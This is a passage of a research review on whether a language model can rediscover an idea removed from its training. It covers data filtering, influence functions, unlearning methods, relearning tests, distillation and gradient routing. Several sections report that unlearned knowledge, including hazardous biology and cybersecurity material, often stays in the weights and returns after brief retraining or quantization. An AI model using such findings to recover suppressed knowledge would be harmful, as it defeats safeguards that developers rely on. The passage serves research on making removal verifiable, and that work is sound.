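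The models had apparently learned the construction from related phrases. When Misra and Mahowald also deleted phrases that treat a plural measurement as a single thing, such as "a few days" or "five miles is a long way", the models gave the unseen construction a 36.5% lower probability on average. Deleting about nine times as many random utterances had a much smaller effect. Deleting phrases like "the beautiful five days", which look even more like the construction, had almost none. When the construction itself stayed in the corpus, deleting the related phrases mattered much less.

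In *Filtered Corpus Training (FiCT) Shows that Language Models Can Generalize from Indirect Evidence*, Patil, Jumelet and colleagues (2024) had tried the same approach on fifteen grammatical patterns. For each pattern, they removed the direct evidence from English Wikipedia text and trained models on the rest. According to a follow-up by William Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, the models could still learn the patterns, and the removal generally had only modest effects. For a few patterns, however, Patil and colleagues removed only the examples that used words from the test, so the training text still contained the pattern with other words.

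More recent results are mixed. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) found that removing direct evidence had limited and uneven effects, and that some models did better without it. But Oba and colleagues found that models generalised only weakly from indirect evidence, a result that William Dai and colleagues acknowledge.

In the follow-up, William Dai and colleagues searched for the indirect evidence without guessing in advance what it would look like, which is the most useful part of the study for anyone who wants to remove traces of an idea. They used influence functions, which estimate how much each training sentence affects a chosen behaviour of the finished model, in this case preferring a grammatical sentence to an ungrammatical one. For each pattern, they set aside the direct evidence, deleted the 60,000 most influential remaining sentences (about 2.5%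 of the corpus), and trained again.

William Dai and colleagues found that deleting sentences with indirect evidence for a pattern lowered accuracy more than deleting 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency. This held for all fifteen patterns, with an extra loss of 3 to 44 percentage points and a median of about 12. Five patterns also had enough direct evidence for a comparison, and for those, deleting 60,000 indirect sentences lowered accuracy more than deleting 60,000 direct ones.

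Searching for shared vocabulary would not have found this evidence. One influential sentence for the rule that separates "her" from "herself" was "Louise assumes that Warren is behind it and confronts him." It shares almost no words with the test sentence, "Carla had explained that Samuel has discussed her", but has a similar structure. Deleting the 60,000 sentences with the most similar vocabulary reduced accuracy less than deleting the influential sentences did. A word search is likely to be just as bad at finding traces of a philosophical argument, and philosophers have no grammar of arguments that would let them search by structure instead.

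Learning a grammatical pattern is easier than inventing a decision theory. Every sentence in the corpus gives the model some practice with grammar, and these models only had to prefer one phrase to another. They were also tiny, with 67 million weights in the influence study. The experiments therefore give little evidence about how often a model would rebuild an abstract argument, but they show that a model can learn much of what direct examples would have taught it even when all of them are deleted from its training data.

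### Rediscovery or leakage?

The phrase "a few days" would exist even if nobody had ever said "a beautiful five days". A model that learns the second from the first is doing what a rediscovery test is meant to detect. But the statements about City 50337 existed only because the researchers knew it was Paris and used that knowledge to write them. The model that named Paris made an impressive inference, but it was decoding information that the researchers had put in those statements.

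A rediscovery test needs the same distinction. The model has rediscovered the idea if it infers it from material that was available before the discovery, but inferring it from material that exists because of the discovery is leakage. Both can involve exactly the same reasoning, so testers can't tell them apart by how clever the model's reasoning was.

The text itself may not show whether Elga's argument influenced it, either. One writer might put Beauty's coin toss on Monday evening to help readers follow that argument, while another might choose Monday evening for no reason. Their stories could be identical and equally helpful to the model, even though Elga's argument influenced only the first.

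Some material fits neither description, because people wrote it after the discovery but would have written it anyway. Since 2009, engineers have published a huge amount on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which policy earns the most reward over a whole task. The field is older than Dai's theory and would have grown without it. A model that reached updateless decision theory from this literature would have had more help than Dai did, but none of it would have come from him. Keeping such material is the main point of targeted removal, so it makes sense to count the result as rediscovery, though an easier one than rediscovery from the texts of 2008.

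To apply the distinction perfectly, testers would need to know what people would have written if nobody had found the idea. They can't know that, so they have to rely on indirect evidence, and dates are the most dependable kind. Citations and links can identify later authors who read Dai, or who read someone who had. But people often pick up an idea in conversation and cite nobody, and many who cite a paper have taken little from it.

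Influence functions could help find traces that nobody would think to look for. Testers would take a model that had learned the idea, choose a behaviour such as preferring a correct statement of it to a subtly wrong one, and rank the training texts by their influence on that behaviour. The top-ranked texts would come from both before and after the discovery, so deleting them all would remove Newcomb's problem along with the traces. Testers could instead delete only the influential texts from after the discovery, though this would also remove some reinforcement learning papers that had nothing to do with Dai.

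Using influence functions for this would take a lot of compute, and the results would be imperfect. William Dai and colleagues used about 5,700 GPU-hours, largely because they trained 270 models to check their method, even though the models were tiny. They also warn that influence functions may overlook redundant evidence, where no single sentence matters much but removing the whole group would have a measurable effect. Many faint traces of the same idea would be redundant in this way.

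### A date limit on one subfield

Testers could avoid judging traces one at a time by applying a date limit to only the idea's subfield. For updateless decision theory, they would keep modern writing on programming, biology and almost everything else, but remove everything about decision theory written after 2008. To exclude Easwaran's post about von Korff as well, they would set the limit at the end of April 2007.

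This has several advantages over removing only statements of the idea. A classifier only has to recognise that a text is about decision theory, which is much easier than recognising one argument in unfamiliar words. It would remove Meacham's paper because of its subject and date, whatever vocabulary he used. It would also remove replies, follow-up puzzles and most of the changes in emphasis, since people usually discuss an idea within its field. The corpus as a whole would lose little.

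The subfield's older literature, including Newcomb's problem and McClennen's work, would also remain, though an overcautious filter might delete it. A corpus made mostly of recent web pages may not contain much of this literature. Testers could add scanned journals and books, or train the model on the old texts several times.

The main difficulty is deciding where the subfield ends. Dai published his theory on a forum about rationality and AI, and his post reads more like computer science than philosophy. Later traces could be in essays on AI safety, papers on game theory, or fiction by people who read the forum. For Sleeping Beauty, testers might remove writing on self-locating belief (belief about who or when one is) from 2000 onward. They would probably miss later physics papers that use similar reasoning to explain probability in the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. Each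 field the testers add removes more traces but also more modern knowledge, and adding every field would amount to an ordinary date cutoff.

Testers could measure this trade-off by training several models, each with a wider limit than the last. Suppose one model finds the theory when the limit covers only decision theory, but another fails when the limit also covers AI safety. Traces of the theory in the AI safety literature may have helped the first model, or the second may have failed because it lacked something legitimate from that literature. Testers would have to read the removed texts to find out which. If a model still succeeds under the widest limit, leakage through traces becomes much less plausible.

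The experiment with old bird names suggests another risk. If everything a model has read about decision theory dates from before 2009, it might answer decision puzzles as though it were 2008, without using the newer mathematics and computer science that targeted removal was meant to preserve. The effect might be small, since the bird-name model was fine-tuned on one narrow kind of data, while this model would train on a varied modern corpus. Testers could check by asking it decision problems that are easier to solve with recent mathematics. They could also put the current date in the prompt.

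## Does unlearning take the idea out of a trained model?

With unlearning, testers can start from a strong model that somebody else has already trained, instead of pretraining a new one on filtered data. Ideally, the unlearned model would match a model trained in the same way on the same corpus minus the target idea. In most experiments so far, however, the idea has stayed in the model's weights, even though the model no longer gives it as an answer to the usual questions.

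### How unlearning works

Testers first collect two sets of text. The forget set contains what the model should lose, such as questions about updateless decision theory with their correct answers. The retain set contains what it should keep, such as questions about Newcomb's problem and general knowledge. Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025), in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, write the general objective in this form:

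L = average of ℓ_forget over the forget set + α × average of ℓ_retain over the retain set

Training changes the weights to minimize L. The retain loss, ℓ_retain, is low when the model predicts the retain set well. It is usually the ordinary training loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct text. The forget loss, ℓ_forget, is low when the model no longer gives the answers in the forget set. The number α balances the two losses. If α is too small, the model loses unrelated abilities, and if it is too large, the model barely forgets.

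The oldest forget loss reverses ordinary training. If *p* is the probability of the unwanted answer, ordinary training raises *p* by minimising −log *p*, and this method, gradient ascent, lowers it by minimising log *p*. But log *p* has no lower limit. It is −4.6 when *p* is 1% and −13.8 when *p* is one in a million, so training keeps pushing down answers that the model would almost never give anyway, and other abilities suffer. While choosing settings for a model with 7 billion weights, Krishnan and colleagues saw it collapse more often than forget effectively. Combining gradient ascent with a retain loss gives a method called gradient difference.

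Preference-style losses make the push fade as the answer becomes less likely. Negative preference optimization (NPO) compares *p* with *p*₀, the probability that the original model gave to the same answer:

ℓ_forget = −(2/β) × log σ(β × log(*p*₀ / *p*))

Here σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how quickly the loss's push on *p* weakens as *p* falls. At the start, when *p* equals *p*₀, the loss pushes *p* down as hard as gradient ascent does. With β at 0.3, it pushes about 22% as hard once *p* has fallen to a thousandth of *p*₀. A simplified version, SimNPO, drops the comparison with the original model and uses the answer's average log-probability per token, so that long and short answers count equally.

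Other methods work on the model's internal representations. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) perturbs the activations in some of the model's layers when it processes text on the forgotten topic, and leaves them unchanged for other text. The later layers then receive scrambled input whenever the topic comes up. Simpler methods train the model to reply "I don't know" or train it on wrong answers. Researchers have also used reinforcement learning to make models unlearn whole algorithms.

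None of these losses directly rewards removing information. The forget loss falls whenever the unwanted answer becomes unlikely, and the easiest way to lower the loss may be to block the answer just before the model gives it.

### Suppression and removal

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give an exact definition of removal. Their example is the founding of the World Health Organization in 1948. Imagine a second world where the organization was founded in 1949, and where developers train a model in the same way and then apply the same unlearning method. If the method removes the date, nobody can tell from the final weights which world a model comes from. In symbols:

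I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Y is the correct answer, θ is the weights after the original training, U(θ) is the weights after unlearning, and I is mutual information, which measures how much you can learn about one thing from another. A model that has only learned to avoid saying "1948" fails this test, because it would have learned to avoid "1949" if that had been the correct answer. The definition covers only facts that nobody could guess from general knowledge.

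Krishnan and colleagues show how much a model's answers can differ from what it stores. They trained small models, with 20 million to 210 million weights, on 10,000 invented biographies and on questions about half of the people in them. The models also learned to answer questions about the other half, scoring around 80%. The researchers then used only questions and answers to make the models unlearn one attribute of some of these people, such as their employer. Afterwards they asked each model which company a person had worked for and, separately, gave it the beginning of a biography to complete.

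Models trained to say "I don't know" stopped answering the questions but still completed the biographies with a score of at least 98%. Gradient ascent made the models worse at both tasks, but it harmed the biographies less than the answers, and the gap widened as the models grew. The larger models therefore kept more of the knowledge behind the answers they stopped giving. This is a problem for a rediscovery test, which needs a model much larger than any of these.

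Suppression can therefore produce both false passes and false failures in a rediscovery test. The model may pass by recalling updateless decision theory through a route the forget set did not cover, or it may reason its way to the theory but fail because it does not state it. A clean reference model would have neither problem.

### Retraining on other facts

In a relearning test, researchers briefly train an unlearned model on related material to see whether it recovers the removed knowledge faster than it could learn it from scratch. If the training material includes the forgotten facts, a quick recovery may only mean that the model learned them again. Deeb and Roger avoid this problem by retraining the model on some of the forgotten facts and testing it on others.

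The retraining test works only if the facts are independent. One dataset consists of twentieth-century events and their years. Knowing that Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975 does not help work out that *Pac-Man* came out in 1980. Suppose a model unlearns both dates, is retrained on the first, and then gets the second right. The retraining data contained no information about *Pac-Man*, so the date must still have been in the weights. Presumably unlearning had given the model a general tendency to get such questions wrong, and retraining removed that tendency.

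Deeb and Roger mostly used Meta's 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model. They compared three ways to unlearn facts (gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers) and limited the strength of each so that accuracy on material the model was meant to keep fell by no more than 5%. They divided each dataset into five parts of 157 questions, retrained the unlearned model on four parts and tested it on the fifth. To check that the model had forgotten the facts and not just their wording, they unlearned the facts as plain sentences but retrained and tested with multiple-choice questions.

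Their measure is the recovery rate:

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining ÷ accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

For knowledge from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method on the historical dates, general exam questions and questions about hazardous subjects. This measure slightly overstates recovery, because guessing among four options already gives a score of 25%. If the original model scored 80%, for example, a model that only guessed would have a recovery rate of 31%. A recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of about 70%, which is more than four fifths of the original's advantage over guessing.

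Deeb and Roger also applied RMU to the dates so aggressively that accuracy on retained material fell to 25%. Retraining still brought back much of what RMU had supposedly removed, so the need to protect other abilities does not explain why unlearning failed.

Their fourth dataset gave a different result, which they first reported incorrectly. It paired invented names with random birth years, so they had to fine-tune the model on it before testing unlearning. In the first version, some names appeared more than once with different birth years, and retraining recovered the unlearned years. After a reviewer asked about duplicates, they fixed the dataset and reran the experiment. In the corrected version, the recovery rate is below 35% for gradient difference and for training on wrong answers, but still high for RMU. A model that had never seen the birth years reached at most 31.2% accuracy after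 the same retraining. If the original model knew nearly all the birth years, the two successful methods left little for retraining to recover.

So unlearning can apparently remove some facts, but the model had learned these in a short fine-tuning session. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes that are easy to reverse. Another possibility is that random birthdays are unusually isolated, whereas the year of a coronation appears alongside much else that a model knows. It is hard to tell which explanation is right from only one fine-tuned dataset. Either way, an unlearning method's success on invented facts that researchers have just taught the model may not carry over to a rediscovery test, which would have to remove an idea that the model encountered throughout pretraining.

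In a further experiment, the researchers hid facts on purpose. They trained the first half of a model's layers on the birthdays until the model got 98% right. They then froze those layers, which kept the birthdays in the weights, and made the second half suppress some people's birthdays but not others'. Accuracy on the suppressed birthdays fell to 35%, but retraining quickly brought it back to 83%. The test can therefore expose hidden facts even when a model suppresses them person by person. It could still miss facts hidden separately in different places, so a low recovery rate does not prove that the information is gone.

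### Changes made after unlearning

Developers often compress a finished model by storing each weight with fewer digits, which is called quantization. This can accidentally undo some unlearning. Suppose a weight was 0.412 before unlearning and 0.418 afterwards. If the compressed format stores weights in steps of 0.05, both values round to 0.40 and the change disappears. A strong retain loss discourages large changes to the model, so the methods that best protect other abilities may also be the easiest to undo this way. Krishnan and colleagues cite a 2025 paper on this problem, *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*.

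Further training on unrelated text might also weaken suppression. Deeb and Roger's results partly support this, since their retraining material contained none of the facts they tested. But it did contain questions of the same kind, so ordinary training to follow instructions could have a much smaller effect. Testers should check for the idea again after every change to the model, and run the rediscovery test on exactly the version they checked.

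### Unlearning a scientific claim

A claim from a research paper is more like a philosophical idea than a date is, because people can word it in many ways and give reasons for it. In *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) built a benchmark, SciUnlearn, to test whether unlearning a claim in one form also removes it in others. They wanted models to be able to drop findings that had since been retracted or disproved.

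The researchers took papers from Dolma, the public corpus behind the Olmo models, and had GPT-5 extract the main claims. The final benchmark has 170 claims from 76 computer science papers, 127 from 78 medical papers and 141 from 91 papers that journals retracted after 2024. One claim is that fine-tuning a multilingual model on English job titles makes it better in English, but worse in other languages, at ranking the skills a job needs.

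GPT-5 also wrote eight questions about each claim: two multiple-choice, two true-or-false, two fill-in-the-blank, and two that ask whether a given reason explains a given assertion. The researchers kept a claim only if Olmo 3 could answer questions about it in at least two formats. They split the remaining questions into two forget sets that cover the same claims. A model that unlearns a claim from one set should also do badly on the other set's questions about that claim.

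They built one retain set from claims in an earlier paper that the source paper cites, and another from background details in the source paper. A rediscovery test would need this kind of retain set, because the model should lose the discovery but keep the earlier work that led to it.

Paul and colleagues tried gradient difference, NPO and SimNPO on Olmo 3 (7 billion weights) and Llama 3 (8 billion weights). They ran NPO and SimNPO both with and without a retain loss. The table gives some of their results for training that could change every weight. The forget-set columns show the share of answers that exactly matched the correct one, and MMLU again measures general knowledge.

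| Model and subject | Method | Unlearned set | Forget set 1 | Forget set 2 | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, computer science | None | None | 94.2% | 89.2% | 58.8% |
| Olmo 3, computer science | Gradient difference | 1 | 55.6% | 87.1% | 56.2% |
| Olmo 3, computer science | SimNPO with retain loss | 1 | 64.7% | 89.2% | 59.0% |
| Olmo 3, computer science | Gradient difference | 2 | 92.4% | 53.9% | 56.1% |
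| Olmo 3, computer science | SimNPO with retain loss | 2 | 92.4% | 46.1% | 59.1% |
| Llama 3, medicine | None | None | 71.9% | 56.5% | 64.8% |
| Llama 3, medicine | NPO with retain loss | 1 | 26.7% | 15.4% | 47.3% |
| Llama 3, medicine | NPO with retain loss | 2 | 30.2% | 7.4% | 43.2% |

The Olmo models did much worse on the questions they had unlearned and almost as well as before on the other questions about the same claims. Loss, a more sensitive measure, showed the same pattern. When a model unlearned the first computer science set through gradient difference, its average loss rose by 2.89 on that set and by only 0.57 on the other. For medicine, the rises were 7.84 and 0.36. The damage spread a little beyond the exact questions, since the average loss on 50 open-ended questions about the computer science claims rose from 1.39 to 2.59.

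The Llama models in the last two rows lost both forget sets, but their general knowledge also fell by 17 to 22 points. Their scores on the forgotten claims are suspiciously low. A model that knew nothing about a claim would still guess about half the true-or-false questions correctly, so a score of 7.4% is far below what ignorance would produce. The model could still answer questions in these formats, because its accuracy on claims from the cited papers rose from 63.3% to 79.1%. It seems to have learned to avoid the right answers, which it can only do reliably if something in its weights still depends on what they are.

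Paul and colleagues conclude that current methods mostly suppress surface patterns and leave the claim in place. Their results fit this conclusion well, but a model may be able to answer some of the questions without having read the paper. Someone who knows about language models could guess that training on English job titles would hurt performance in other languages, and the fill-in-the-blank questions offer both possible answers. Llama 3 answered 93.7% of the first computer science set correctly before unlearning, even though the researchers had used only Olmo 3 to select the questions.

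In a check for memory, Olmo 3 gave much higher probabilities to the benchmark's answers than to answers drawn from 97 samples of papers published in 2025, after its corpus ended. But the benchmark included only claims that Olmo 3 could already answer questions about, which may account for part of the difference. A model that still answers the second set correctly could therefore be remembering the claim or working it out from what it retains. This uncertainty makes removal harder to check, and resolving it is the main purpose of a rediscovery test.

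The true-or-false questions may also make the forgetting look narrower than it was. After a version of gradient difference that trained only a small set of added weights, Olmo 3 got 68 of the 101 true-or-false questions in the first set wrong and none of the 101 in the second. In the example that Paul and colleagues print, the answer to one question about the claim is "true" and the answer to the other is "false". If the two sets generally differ this way, a model that had learned to call these claims false would fail the first set and answer every question in the second correctly. This cannot explain the whole difference, because errors were also more common on the first set of multiple-choice questions (15.2%) than on the second (6.5%).

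The same model often judged an assertion and a reason correctly but not whether the reason explained the assertion. Before unlearning, Olmo 3 made about 69 errors on the 418 background questions from the source papers. Afterwards it made 94 on the assertion-and-reason questions alone, although the testers had meant it to keep this material. To rediscover an idea, a model needs to recognize when one thing explains another, and multiple-choice exams like MMLU would barely detect the loss of this ability.

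According to the conference abstract for this work, *Can Large Language Models Truly Forget Scientific Claims?*, unlearning claims is fundamentally harder than unlearning ordinary facts. That is plausible, but the experiments did not test ordinary facts under the same conditions. They also left out methods such as RMU that change internal representations, and Paul and colleagues think these might target claims better.

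### Is a niche idea easier to forget?

Krishnan and colleagues repeated their work on a real model, Olmo with 7 billion weights, to see whether facts that were common in its training data were harder to unlearn. They used three sets of harmless facts: capital cities, book authors, and a mixture of questions from Wikipedia. For each fact, they counted how often its two parts appeared within 200 tokens of each other in Dolma. For example, *Twilight* appears near Stephenie Meyer's name 209,420 times, while *Dead to the World* appears near Charlaine Harris's name 114 times. They made the model unlearn either 100 common facts or 100 rare ones from each set, and used facts of medium frequency as the retain set.

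In every experiment, the model forgot rare facts more thoroughly than common ones. After unlearning common facts, it often still answered reworded questions about them. When it did stop, it still recognised the right answers, never scoring below 99% on a test of whether a given answer was true or false. The results were similar for the invented biographies. After gradient ascent, the smallest model kept about 20 points more of its completion score on biographies that had appeared ten times as often in training, even though gradient ascent had stopped it from answering questions equally effectively for both groups.

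In Paul and colleagues' study of claims, papers usually had fewer citations when unlearning one set of questions also damaged the other than when the damage stayed within one set. The two studies agree, although citations are only a rough guide to how much of a training corpus discusses a paper.

This is encouraging for unlearning updateless decision theory, which few people outside a small community have written about. It also suggests that general relativity, Hassabis's choice, would be a very poor target, since a modern corpus contains many textbooks, articles and forum posts that explain it.

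The studies do not establish how rare an idea has to be. Among the facts that Krishnan and colleagues call rare, the typical book and author appear together 124 times and the typical country and capital 4,897 times. In both sets, they unlearned the rare facts more easily than the common ones, so there is no sign of a threshold. An idea's frequency is also much harder to count than a fact's, because statements of the idea may share no wording.

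The theory's parts also differ in how often they appear in training data. The names "updateless decision theory" and "counterfactual mugging" are rare, so unlearning should remove them easily. Expected value, strategies and commitments are common, and testers want to keep them anyway. The idea that an agent should stick to the best policy, even when it can see that another act would turn out better, falls in between. It may appear in many texts that never name the theory, including stories about people who keep promises to their own disadvantage. Unlearning could remove the name and the formula but leave this idea almost untouched, and testers could then mistake what the model retained for rediscovery.

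Testers would need access to the training corpus to study any of this. Ai2's *Machine unlearning with Olmo* (2025) points out that researchers cannot do this kind of frequency analysis on most language models, because nobody outside the company that trained the model knows what was in the training data. Testers can therefore say least about how well unlearning should work on the strongest models, which are the most interesting ones to test.

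### Can retraining show that one idea has gone?

Deeb and Roger's method needs many independent facts, but the parts of an idea depend on one another. If testers retrained a model on Dai's formula and then asked about counterfactual mugging, the model could work out that it should pay. If they retrained it on several puzzles with the updateless answer to each, it could infer the rule. In both cases, a good score would show only that the model can reason. Deeb and Roger acknowledge the same limit for skills such as coding, where learning one part helps with the rest.

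Testers could get around this by treating whole ideas as the independent items. They would make one model unlearn twenty ideas from distant fields, retrain it on ten of them, and see whether the other ten came back. Ideas from other fields don't teach a model how to respond to a predictor, so if retraining on them restored updateless decision theory, the model must have retained it through the unlearning. Deeb and Roger similarly grouped their exam questions into broad categories with little in common. When they retrained on four categories and tested a fifth, most of the lost accuracy came back.

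With only ten ideas left for testing, one or two unexpected successes would be hard to interpret, whereas Deeb and Roger tested 157 facts at a time. A strong model might also produce one of the ten ideas after retraining by rediscovering it rather than remembering it. Testers could reduce this risk by asking for very short answers, which leave the model little room to work anything out, or by asking it to recognise a correct statement of the idea among subtly wrong ones.

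Testers could also ask about arbitrary details connected to the idea. Nobody can deduce that Dai called the algorithm's source code S and its input X, that the usual prize in counterfactual mugging is $10,000, or that the post appeared in 2009. These details are nearly independent of one another, so testers could retrain the model on some and ask about the others. If the others returned too, the model would still be storing text about the theory. If they did not, the result would be less informative, because the model could well have kept the idea and lost the details, just as people often remember an argument long after forgetting where they read it.

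The most direct comparison is with a model that never saw the idea. Deeb and Roger define removal by imagining that the answer had been different, but updateless decision theory has no obvious alternative that a corpus could have contained, so the natural substitute is a corpus without the theory. Testers would train one model with the idea and one without it, put both through the same unlearning procedure, and then teach both the idea from the same few texts. If the model that had once known the idea learned it faster, unlearning had left something behind. Both models should go through unlearning because the procedure may itself make learning faster or slower.

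This would also answer a fair objection to relearning tests. Even if unlearning removed an idea perfectly, the model would still retain information about the problems the idea solves, the objections to it and the neighbouring theories, so it might relearn the idea from a few examples. The clean reference model would contain most of the same information, so any help it also got from that information would not count against the unlearning method.

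Training a clean reference model for a frontier system would cost as much as filtering, which would make unlearning pointless. Testers could instead train small clean models once, use them to find out which unlearning methods pass, and apply the best method to a large model. But Krishnan and colleagues found that larger models kept more of what they had apparently unlearned, so a method that passed on a small model might only suppress the idea in a large one.

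## Can a model be trained so that one idea can be cut out cleanly?

Filtering fails when the filter misses a text, and unlearning has to start from weights that already contain the idea. Several methods fall between the two. One copies an unlearned model's behaviour into new weights. Others train a model from the start so that what it learns about the target collects in a part that testers can delete. Nobody seems to have used any of them to remove a single philosophical argument, but some work much better than filtering when relevant texts are unlabelled.

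### Copying an unlearned model into fresh weights

Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate the predictions of another, the teacher. Developers normally use it to make smaller, cheaper models. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), Lee, Foote and colleagues used it to make unlearning harder to undo.

They first showed that two models can give nearly the same outputs while their weights hold different knowledge. They trained a model with 100 million weights on equal amounts of English and Korean, and a clean reference model on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the clean model's predictions in both languages, until their outputs were almost indistinguishable. But when they fine-tuned both on Korean, the bilingual model learned it much faster, so it must have kept a good deal of its Korean. A third model, which started from random weights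 and was trained to imitate the same clean model, learned Korean about as slowly as the clean model did. A similar experiment with multiplication and division gave the same result.

The loss function helps explain this. At each position in a text, distillation minimises

Σ P_T(w) × log(P_T(w) / P_S(w))

The sum runs over every possible next token w, and P_T and P_S are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give it. The formula treats the token that actually comes next like any other. A student that trains on a page explaining updateless decision theory therefore learns only what the teacher would have predicted there. If the teacher's predictions don't convey the theory, a student that starts with random weights has no way to learn it. But a student that already knows the theory only has to stop using it to match the teacher's predictions. The loss is then zero, so training doesn't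 remove the knowledge still stored in the student's weights.

Lee and colleagues then replaced the clean teacher with unlearned ones. The distilled students relearned the removed material much more slowly than their teachers, and in some cases about as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. The result depended on how well the teacher had unlearned. In arithmetic, RMU left its teacher with 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction and 6.8% on multiplication and division. MaxEnt, which makes predictions on the forget set as uniform as possible, left its teacher with 80% and 1.3%, and its student was more resistant to relearning.

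Training a student from random weights is expensive, so the researchers also tried starting from a damaged copy of the unlearned model:

starting weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random noise

β sets the scale of the noise. With α at 0, the copy is undamaged, and raising α destroys more of what it stores. The student then needs more distillation to recover its useful abilities, but it also becomes harder to reteach the unwanted ones. At its strongest setting, the method matched the resistance of filtering with a reported 60–80% of the compute of full retraining.

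That range counts training steps, but each distillation step also runs the teacher, which adds about a third to the compute. If the steps are otherwise equal, the total is between 80% and 107% of the compute needed for retraining, so the saving may be small or non-existent. The saving in labelling is more dependable, since the unlearning step needed labels for less than 0.01% of the pretraining data.

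The method did less well on Gemma-2-2B, an existing Google model with 2 billion weights. It slowed the relearning of hazardous biology and cybersecurity, but the average MMLU score fell by 4.88%, and other methods balanced forgetting and general ability about as well. Lee and colleagues suspect they distilled too briefly, on only 0.015% as much text as Google used for pretraining.

The main problem with using distillation for a rediscovery test is that the student copies the teacher's faults. If the teacher still answers some questions about a claim, as Paul and colleagues' models did, the student would learn the claim too. It would also learn any tendency the teacher has to avoid the right answer. Testers could make one teacher unlearn twenty ideas and distil it once, but every new set of ideas would need another distillation.

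### Steering the target into its own weights

In normal training, every text can change every weight. The model predicts the text, then software works backwards through the network to calculate the gradient, which is used to adjust each weight to reduce the error. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) multiply parts of the gradient by numbers that depend on the text, usually 0 or 1. A text about the target idea can then change one region of the network without changing another.

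Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stricter version called selective gradient masking. It works like this:

1. Before training, the developers reserve a small part of each layer for the target. Shilov and colleagues reserved one of 32 attention heads, which carry information between positions in the text, and 64 of the 2,048 or 4,096 hidden units.
2. For a text labelled as target material, the model uses all its weights to make predictions. The software then sets the gradient to zero for every weight outside the reserved part, so only that part learns from the text.
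3. For a text labelled as material to keep, the software switches the reserved part off, and the rest of the model learns to manage without it.
4. For an unlabelled text, training proceeds as usual and can change any weight.
5. After training, the developers set the reserved weights to zero.

Step 4 could let in statements of the idea that the labelling missed, but Cloud and colleagues propose that a process they call absorption prevents much of this. The reserved part first learns to recognise the target from labelled texts. When the model then trains on an unlabelled text about the same subject, the reserved part is already active and predicts much of it correctly. This leaves little error to correct, so the other weights should learn less of the material.

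Cloud and colleagues tested this by training a model with 28 million weights on children's stories. They tried to remove what it learned from stories that mentioned forests, trees or woodland, which made up about a fifth of the total. When they labelled only some of those stories, gradient routing removed more of this learning than filtering did, even after they retrained the models on 64 of the unwanted stories. But gradient routing also made the model worse at the other stories. When they labelled all the unwanted stories, filtering resisted retraining best, and gradient routing did no better than the unlearning method RMU after they accounted for the damage to performance on other stories.

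Shilov and colleagues measured the leak more directly. They trained a model with 64 million weights on stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the knowledge to be deleted. In one run they left a fifth of the Spanish, about 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After the deletion, the model predicted Spanish as well as an ordinary model would after seeing 965,000 tokens of it, a leak of 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. The leak stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled. For filtering it is 100% by definition, since the model learns normally from every text the filter misses. Larger models leaked less, but none of the models tested was larger than this one.

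In the invented example where a filter misses 1,000 statements of updateless decision theory, a model with a leak of 0.5% to 2% would learn about as much from those statements as it would from 5 to 20 under filtering. That is around the level where models start to learn facts. But the unlabelled Spanish was a random share of the same translated stories, so it looked just like the labelled Spanish, whereas unusual paraphrases of an idea would look different from the labelled text.

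### Would the reserved part absorb a paraphrase?

Cloud and colleagues also tried much narrower labels. In a model with 303 million weights, they routed only the word "California" to one of the numbers that carry information between layers. After training, the words most closely aligned with that number included "Oregon", "Colorado" and "Sacramento", though they had not routed those words.

They then tried a larger model, with 700 million weights, and routed just 20 tokens, such as "virus" and "COVID". They deleted the reserved part, repaired the model with a little ordinary text and retrained it on two biology texts. Its loss was then 0.182 higher than before on biology and 0.032 higher on ordinary web text. Leaving the 20 tokens out of the calculation only reduced the biology increase to 0.171, so the reserved part had absorbed more than the labelled words. But the deletion was not very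 clean, because before the repair it had raised the loss on ordinary text even more than on biology.

A philosophical paraphrase would be a harder case. "Virus" and "infection" often appear in the same passages, but the stories of Meacham's Eve and Nesov's mugger have few words in common. The reserved part would absorb both only if the model detected the same reasoning in each, and a small model may not. Because there are so few labelled texts, the reserved part might need to be trained on each one many times.

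In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) try to confine memorised passages to particular neurons, which requires every copy of a passage to use the same neurons. When half the copies had inconsistent labels, the method isolated memorised text less well. If testers fail to recognise some paraphrases as the same idea, that idea might similarly spread through the model and be harder to remove cleanly.

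Absorption can also remove related ideas that should stay. A reserved part that collects updateless decision theory might also collect Newcomb's problem and McClennen's resolute choice. Shilov and colleagues' experiment with Wikipedia gives some idea of the damage. They trained models with 254 million weights and tried to remove biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. One filter removed only the biology articles, and a stricter one also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science. The table shows what share of an ordinary model's training compute would be enough to reach the same performance.

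| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and earth science | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter, biology only | 5% | 93% | 110% |
| Filter, related subjects too | 4% | 33% | 115% |
| Selective gradient masking | 1% | 62% | 95% |

The filtered models exceed 100% on general knowledge because the compute freed by filtering was used to train them on other articles. Masking removed the most knowledge of biology, but it also removed far more knowledge of neighbouring subjects than the narrow filter did.

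Step 3 offers a partial remedy, because testers could label Newcomb's problem, McClennen's work and the absent-minded driver as material to keep, which would force the rest of the model to learn them. Shilov and colleagues picked the texts to keep at random from everything outside biology, so they did not test how well this labelling preserves the ideas closest to the one being removed.

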